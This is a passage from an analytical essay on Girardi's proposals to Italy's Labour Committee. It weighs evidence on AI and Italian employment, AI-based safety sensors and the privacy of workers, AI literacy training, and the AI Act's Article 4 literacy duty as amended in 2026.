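In Italy, call-centre employers themselves expected job losses. According to Dagnino, two industry associations told the committee that voice recognition and generative AI would reduce the number of operators, and that the sector could not absorb everyone who lost their job.

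Italy's national figures for 2025 show no general loss of jobs. According to the OECD, employment reached record levels and was still growing by 1.7% a year in May 2025, with unemployment at 6.5%. But the OECD's *Prospettive dell'occupazione OCSE 2026* (2026) reports that real wages in early 2026 were 6.1% lower than five years before, the widest gap among the large OECD economies. Inflation is a likelier explanation than AI, because prices had risen sharply before most Italian companies used AI.

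Italy may also lose fewer jobs to AI at first. Di Michele, in *Labour*, reports on a study by the credit insurer Coface and its partner OEM, which found Italy less exposed than other countries because of its large manufacturing and commercial sectors. Dagnino adds that small firms, which dominate the Italian economy, have been slow to adopt AI, and many witnesses thought this was a danger because Italy could fall behind in productivity. National totals can also hide losses among particular groups. A survey of Italian occupations by the staffing company Randstad (2025) found that the workers most at risk from automation were mainly young men with little education, many of them foreign. Girardi's slides on AI and jobs cover consultants and copywriters but hardly touch on these workers.

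### Sensors and deaths at work

At the end of her slides, Girardi turned to manual work and argued that AI could reduce accidents. She cited 1,090 deaths at work in Italy in 2022 and 657 from January to August 2023, or about three a day. Her arithmetic is roughly right, since the totals work out to 2.99 a day in 2022 and 2.70 a day in the first eight months of 2023. She named no source, but the figures are probably the official counts of reported deaths. Those counts include people killed travelling to or from work, whose deaths sensors on machines could not prevent.

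She proposed three uses of AI:

1. Predictive maintenance, in which software finds signs of wear so that the company can repair a machine before it fails.
2. Live analysis of a machine's data, so that the system can stop it before it malfunctions.
3. Connected sensors that record the surroundings and what workers do near a machine. When the system detects a dangerous situation, it stops the machine or warns the worker with a light, a sound or a vibration.

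All three are plausible, and the third could prevent accidents in which the machine works perfectly but someone's hand is in the wrong place. But Girardi cited no trial, so we can't tell from her slides how many deaths the systems would prevent. Suppose, for illustration, that one death in five involves a machine that sensors could stop, and that the sensors work half the time. They would then prevent about 109 of the 1,090 deaths. A real estimate would need accident records by cause and a comparison of similar factories with and without the sensors. It would also need the rate of false alarms, because workers who hear ten a day will start to ignore them or switch the system off.

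The three uses differ just as much in their effect on privacy. The first two need data about machines and hardly any about people. The third requires the employer to record workers' movements, and the same records could show who works slowly or takes long breaks. Girardi did not mention this, although privacy is one of the seven requirements in the EU guidelines.

Italian law has long dealt with the problem. In May 2024, the president of the data protection authority reminded the committee that privacy was first recognised in Italy through the Workers' Statute, the labour law of 1970 (Garante per la protezione dei dati personali, 2024). Under the statute, employers may install equipment that can monitor staff if they need it for safety, but they must first get the agreement of the unions or permission from the labour inspectorate.

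The AI Act also classes AI for managing workers as high-risk, and employers will have to inform workers and their representatives before using such a system. An amendment in 2026 postponed the high-risk rules, so this duty won't apply before December 2027. The Act bans systems that infer people's emotions at work, except for medical and safety purposes. An employer could therefore try to justify intrusive monitoring by calling it a safety measure.

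Much of the benefit is available without tracking individuals. A sensor can stop a press when anyone's hand enters the danger zone, without identifying the worker or storing the event under a name. Employers could start with maintenance and anonymous sensors, and add individual tracking only where accident records show that these are not enough.

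## What does she think people should learn about AI, and would it help?

Girardi proposes education at almost every level, from schools to the civil service, in response to the changes she forecast for work. She told the Labour Committee that Italy lacked the skills to bring AI into small firms and public offices and wasn't doing enough about it. She was right that people without digital skills risk being shut out, though "poor" is not quite the right word for that. It is much less certain that courses make people better at judging an AI system's output, and there are no public results for Pop AI's own teaching.

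### Her proposals, audience by audience

Nearly all of the proposals are on one slide from November 2023, where Girardi listed them by audience:

- **Everyone** should learn what AI is, what it is not, how it works, what its risks are and how to manage them.
- **Teachers** should have training. She didn't specify the content or the hours.
- **Companies** should have to train their employees in AI before they can get public funds, under an "Industria 6.0" plan named after Italy's earlier incentives for industry.
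- **Public administration** needs a plan to bring in AI experts. She pointed to the United States, probably meaning President Biden's order of two weeks earlier, which told federal agencies to hire them.
- **Universities and technical institutes** should work out how many AI specialists Italy needs and attract students to the courses, including more women.

She also wanted Italy to rethink education as a whole, because AI could do many tasks better than people. She didn't say which subjects should get more or less attention.

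Girardi's list for everyone is the closest to Pop AI's mission, and its content is well chosen. Company courses often focus on productivity and how to use a tool, according to *An operational framework for AI literacy in the workplace* (2026), a policy brief from the European think tank Interface. Responsible use also requires people to know how a system fails and whom it could harm, and Girardi's list could cover both.

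Her proposal for companies is the most concrete, and it could reach firms that would not otherwise train anyone. But some of its effect would be wasted on firms that already plan to train staff. In a 2025 World Economic Forum survey that Interface cites, 77% of firms planned to train staff to work alongside AI. A ministry would also need proof of training, and the easiest proof is a certificate of attendance. Interface advises against certifying AI literacy yet, because certificates could encourage box-ticking and untested courses. It would be better to ask each firm which employees use which systems and what they have learned to check. An accountant who uses a chatbot needs to verify figures, while someone who oversees recruitment software needs to recognise bias and know when to overrule the software.

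To show the shortage of specialists, Girardi used a chart of total ICT graduates in Italy and four other countries. Graduates per head would have been a fairer comparison, since totals favour Germany with its larger population. She gave no reason on the slide for wanting more women. Women&Tech's *If artificial intelligence were a woman?* (2022), which announced an online conference where she was not a listed speaker, says that having few women help to develop AI systems affects what the systems do. That is plausible, and the EU guidelines also recommend hiring people from varied backgrounds, but a mixed team can still train a system on biased data.

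### Will people without digital skills be the "new poor"?

Girardi wrote for the deputies that "gli analfabeti digitali saranno i nuovi poveri" (the digitally illiterate will be the new poor). She expected a digital divide to increase inequality, and argued that people will need basic digital skills to take an active part in society. Her two examples were voting and SPID, the digital identity that Italians use to log in to public services. SPID is a good example, because someone who can't log in may struggle to see a tax record or apply for a benefit. Voting is a weaker one, since Italians vote on paper in national elections.

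The problem was large when she spoke. Eurostat found that about 46% of Italians aged 16 to 74 had at least basic digital skills in 2023, compared with about 56% across the EU. The standard is low, since Eurostat asks whether people have recently done simple things online, in areas such as finding information and protecting personal data. The survey also leaves out people over 74, who probably have the most difficulty.

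But if more than half of adults lacked these skills, they can't all have been poor or about to become poor. Many have a secure pension, or a daughter who deals with websites for them. They lose independence and access to services more than income. Poverty may also cause the lack of skills, since people with little money or schooling have had fewer chances to learn, and a computer course alone won't raise a low wage.

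Research on who gains from AI also gives more reason for optimism than her phrase does. As Girardi herself told the deputies, the weaker performers among the Boston consultants improved most with GPT-4. If that holds more widely, AI could narrow the gap between strong and weak workers who use it, while leaving those who don't use it further behind.

The employer partly determines which side of that second gap a worker is on. According to Eurostat figures cited by Interface, 20% of EU enterprises with ten or more employees used AI in 2025, up from 13.5% a year earlier. The share ranged from 5.2% in Romania to 42% in Denmark, and was 55% among large enterprises across the EU. A capable bookkeeper in a small firm may therefore have less chance to benefit from AI than a mediocre one in a bank. This supports Girardi's concern about small firms, but also means that individual ignorance explains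 only part of the divide.

Basic digital skills are also different from AI literacy. Someone can use SPID without trouble and still believe a tax rule that a chatbot invented. Talking to an AI system may work well for people who can't fill in an online form. For people in their eighties, a staffed counter or a telephone line would often help sooner than a course.

### What Pop AI has done

The clearest record of Pop AI's work comes from AI-LEAP, a research project led by the University of Turin on using AI in education and teaching people about AI. One part of the project trains abilities children need to understand machine learning. For example, a child building a data set has to think about what could and could not belong to a category. According to AI-LEAP's *Project*, Pop AI and Treccani Futura were to help spread the results, practices and tools in schools. A 2023 presentation by AI-LEAP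 also lists Pop AI as a local partner in its strand on professional training. So Pop AI's job was mainly to pass on what researchers had developed. That is a useful role for a small association, and it gives Pop AI's material a better foundation than most public courses have.

Pop AI also helped organise an open event at the Piazza dei Mestieri in Turin, apparently in spring 2024, on overcoming fears of AI and using it safely. The project presented its first-year results there, according to AI-LEAP's *Events and Labs*. ICTP's *PoPAI* (2023), an entry in the programme of a workshop for researchers on machine learning in citizen science, lists a one-hour remote session by Girardi on 1 March 2023.

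None of these sources gives an attendance figure, and there is no known evaluation of what Pop AI's audiences learned. Other Italian projects at least publish participation figures. In a presentation on the school project imparIAmo, Bardi (2025) counted 50 schools in 16 regions, 328 teachers and head teachers, and more than 1,800 students. These figures show the project's scale but don't measure what participants learned.

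*Report on ADR Awareness Centre activities and awareness day Period 2* (Ahmadi Zeleti and Vornhagen, 2025) describes a related effort at Adra, two online awareness days that the EU-funded project Adra-e ran for "society at large" in 2024 and 2025. Together they drew just over 100 participants from 16 countries, so they can hardly have reached the general public. The project also built an online library of more than 100 educational resources, which was to pass to Adra. The researchers sorted these by subject and found many on technology and data but fewer on skills and fundamental rights, the subjects a public educator would need most.

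Girardi also proposed training teachers, which was already under way elsewhere. AI4T, a European project led by education ministries, set out to build a course that trains teachers to use AI in class. It started from the view that AI in education should not be left to the market alone.

### What the AI Act requires of employers

Since 2 February 2025, Article 4 of the AI Act has required organisations to address AI literacy if they provide AI systems or use them in their work, whatever their size or sector. The Act defines AI literacy as the skills, knowledge and understanding people need to use AI in an informed way and to be aware of its opportunities, risks and possible harm. The original wording, reproduced in SpringLex's *Article 4 AI literacy* (2024), required organisations to ensure "to their best extent, a sufficient level of AI literacy" among their staff and others who operate AI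 for them.

That wording lasted less than 18 months. In the Digital Omnibus, a package of amendments to the Act, the Commission proposed removing the duty on organisations and leaving itself and national governments to encourage literacy, according to Cuatrecasas' *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published*. The Parliament refused and voted in March 2026 for a duty to "support" literacy instead. Law firms disagree about how much of the Parliament's position survived. Cuatrecasas finds its formula almost word for word in the final text, while A&O Shearman's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) describes a compromise between a voluntary model favoured by the Council, which represents the governments, and the Parliament's more prescriptive text.

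Since 27 July 2026, organisations have had to take "measures to support the development of AI literacy", but the law now states that they don't have to guarantee that any individual reaches a particular level. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) explains in its recitals that a strict duty didn't suit every organisation and especially burdened smaller firms.

The German regulator, the Bundesnetzagentur, explains in *AI literacy* what the new rule means in practice. Employers need no certificates, standard courses or AI officer, and can design the training themselves. But the regulator advises them to keep records, because a lack of AI literacy could count as a breach of their duty of care, particularly if someone is harmed.

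Suppose a firm with 12 employees uses a chatbot to answer customers, and holds one session explaining that chatbots can invent facts. If nobody remembers the session a month later, the firm would have had trouble claiming a "sufficient level" of literacy under the old text, but it has a better defence under the new one because it took a measure.

Article 4 covers firms that never ask for public money, which Girardi's proposal does not. Her proposal would have a more immediate consequence for firms that do ask, because they would get no funds without training. Neither does much for the wider public. The Parliament had also wanted the Commission and governments to support literacy across the population, according to the European Parliament's *Simplification of the implementation of harmonised rules on artificial intelligence*. Under the final Article 4, they only have to help organisations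 with their own duty. A woman whose bank uses AI to assess her loan application is an "affected person" in the Act's definition of literacy, but Article 4 gives her no right to be taught anything.

### Better judgement, or only more confidence?

People can learn a lot about AI and still not notice when it is wrong, and the difference is hard to measure with the available tests. Interface cites a 2024 review of AI literacy tests, which found that the validated ones were made for students and the general population, not workplaces. Few had been checked for more than basic validity, and none had been checked across cultures. So an employer who buys a course has no established way to tell whether it worked.

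Italian research on teaching about AI is at an early stage. *AI Computational and Ethical Awareness in Italian High Schools*, by Benevenuta and Treglia, reports preliminary results after six of ten planned workshops. The workshops were meant to help students realise that AI is not smarter than they are and to fear it less. Reducing fear may be worthwhile, but it is a change of attitude, and students who fear AI less may also check it less. The claim that AI is not smarter than students is also outdated, since current models do most school exercises better than most students. Girardi's warning that AI could outdo people at many tasks is a better starting point for a lesson. Biagini's doctoral thesis on Italian schools and teacher training, *Artificial Intelligence Literacy* (2025), treats defining and measuring literacy as part of promoting it, which seems the right approach.

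The experiment with the Boston consultants was, in effect, a randomised test of a very short course. On the problem that GPT-4 handled badly, consultants who had been taught to write prompts did worse than those who were only given the tool. The course taught them how to get more out of the model, so we can't infer how a course on errors and risks would have done. But the result is a reason for concern about Girardi's company plan, because many firms would choose to teach prompt-writing if any AI training earned them public money.

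A proper test would ask people to judge a mix of right and wrong AI answers before and after a course, and compare their results with those of a similar group that hadn't taken it yet. It would have to count both wrong answers accepted and right answers rejected. Imagine 100 answers, 20 of them wrong. Before the course, a student rejects 10 of the wrong answers and 8 of the right ones, so she makes 82 correct decisions. Afterwards she rejects 15 of the wrong ones but also 30 of the right ones, so she makes only 65. She catches more errors, but the course has mostly made her more suspicious. Asking her to guess her own score each time would show whether her confidence had changed in line with her ability. Pop AI could run a simple version of this test on paper with two school classes.

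### Does literacy shift the blame to users?

Some critics would object that the whole programme leaves users to make up for defective products. If a chatbot gives false medical advice, the company that sells it can answer that people should have known to check. Tafani makes a similar complaint about human supervisors, who take the blame for systems they can't control. Girardi's list is open to this objection because she asks ordinary people to learn how to manage the risks of AI, while her slides for the deputies contain nothing on audits or compensation.

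The reply is that oversight and redress don't work without informed people. A doctor who is allowed to overrule a diagnostic system will only use that power well if she knows where the system tends to fail. The AI Act's recital on literacy similarly lists the protection of fundamental rights and "democratic control" among the purposes of AI literacy. Article 4 puts the duty to act on organisations, so an employer can't simply blame an untrained clerk.

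That reply works better for people with some authority over a system than for people subject to its decisions. A job applicant turned down by software can't tell from one rejection whether it treats women worse than men, however much she knows about AI. Someone has to compare hundreds of decisions, and only the employer, the software's maker or an auditor has the data. It would help her to know that software was involved, that she can ask for an explanation and where to complain. Girardi's list of what everyone should learn doesn't include how to challenge a decision, which Pop AI could easily add.
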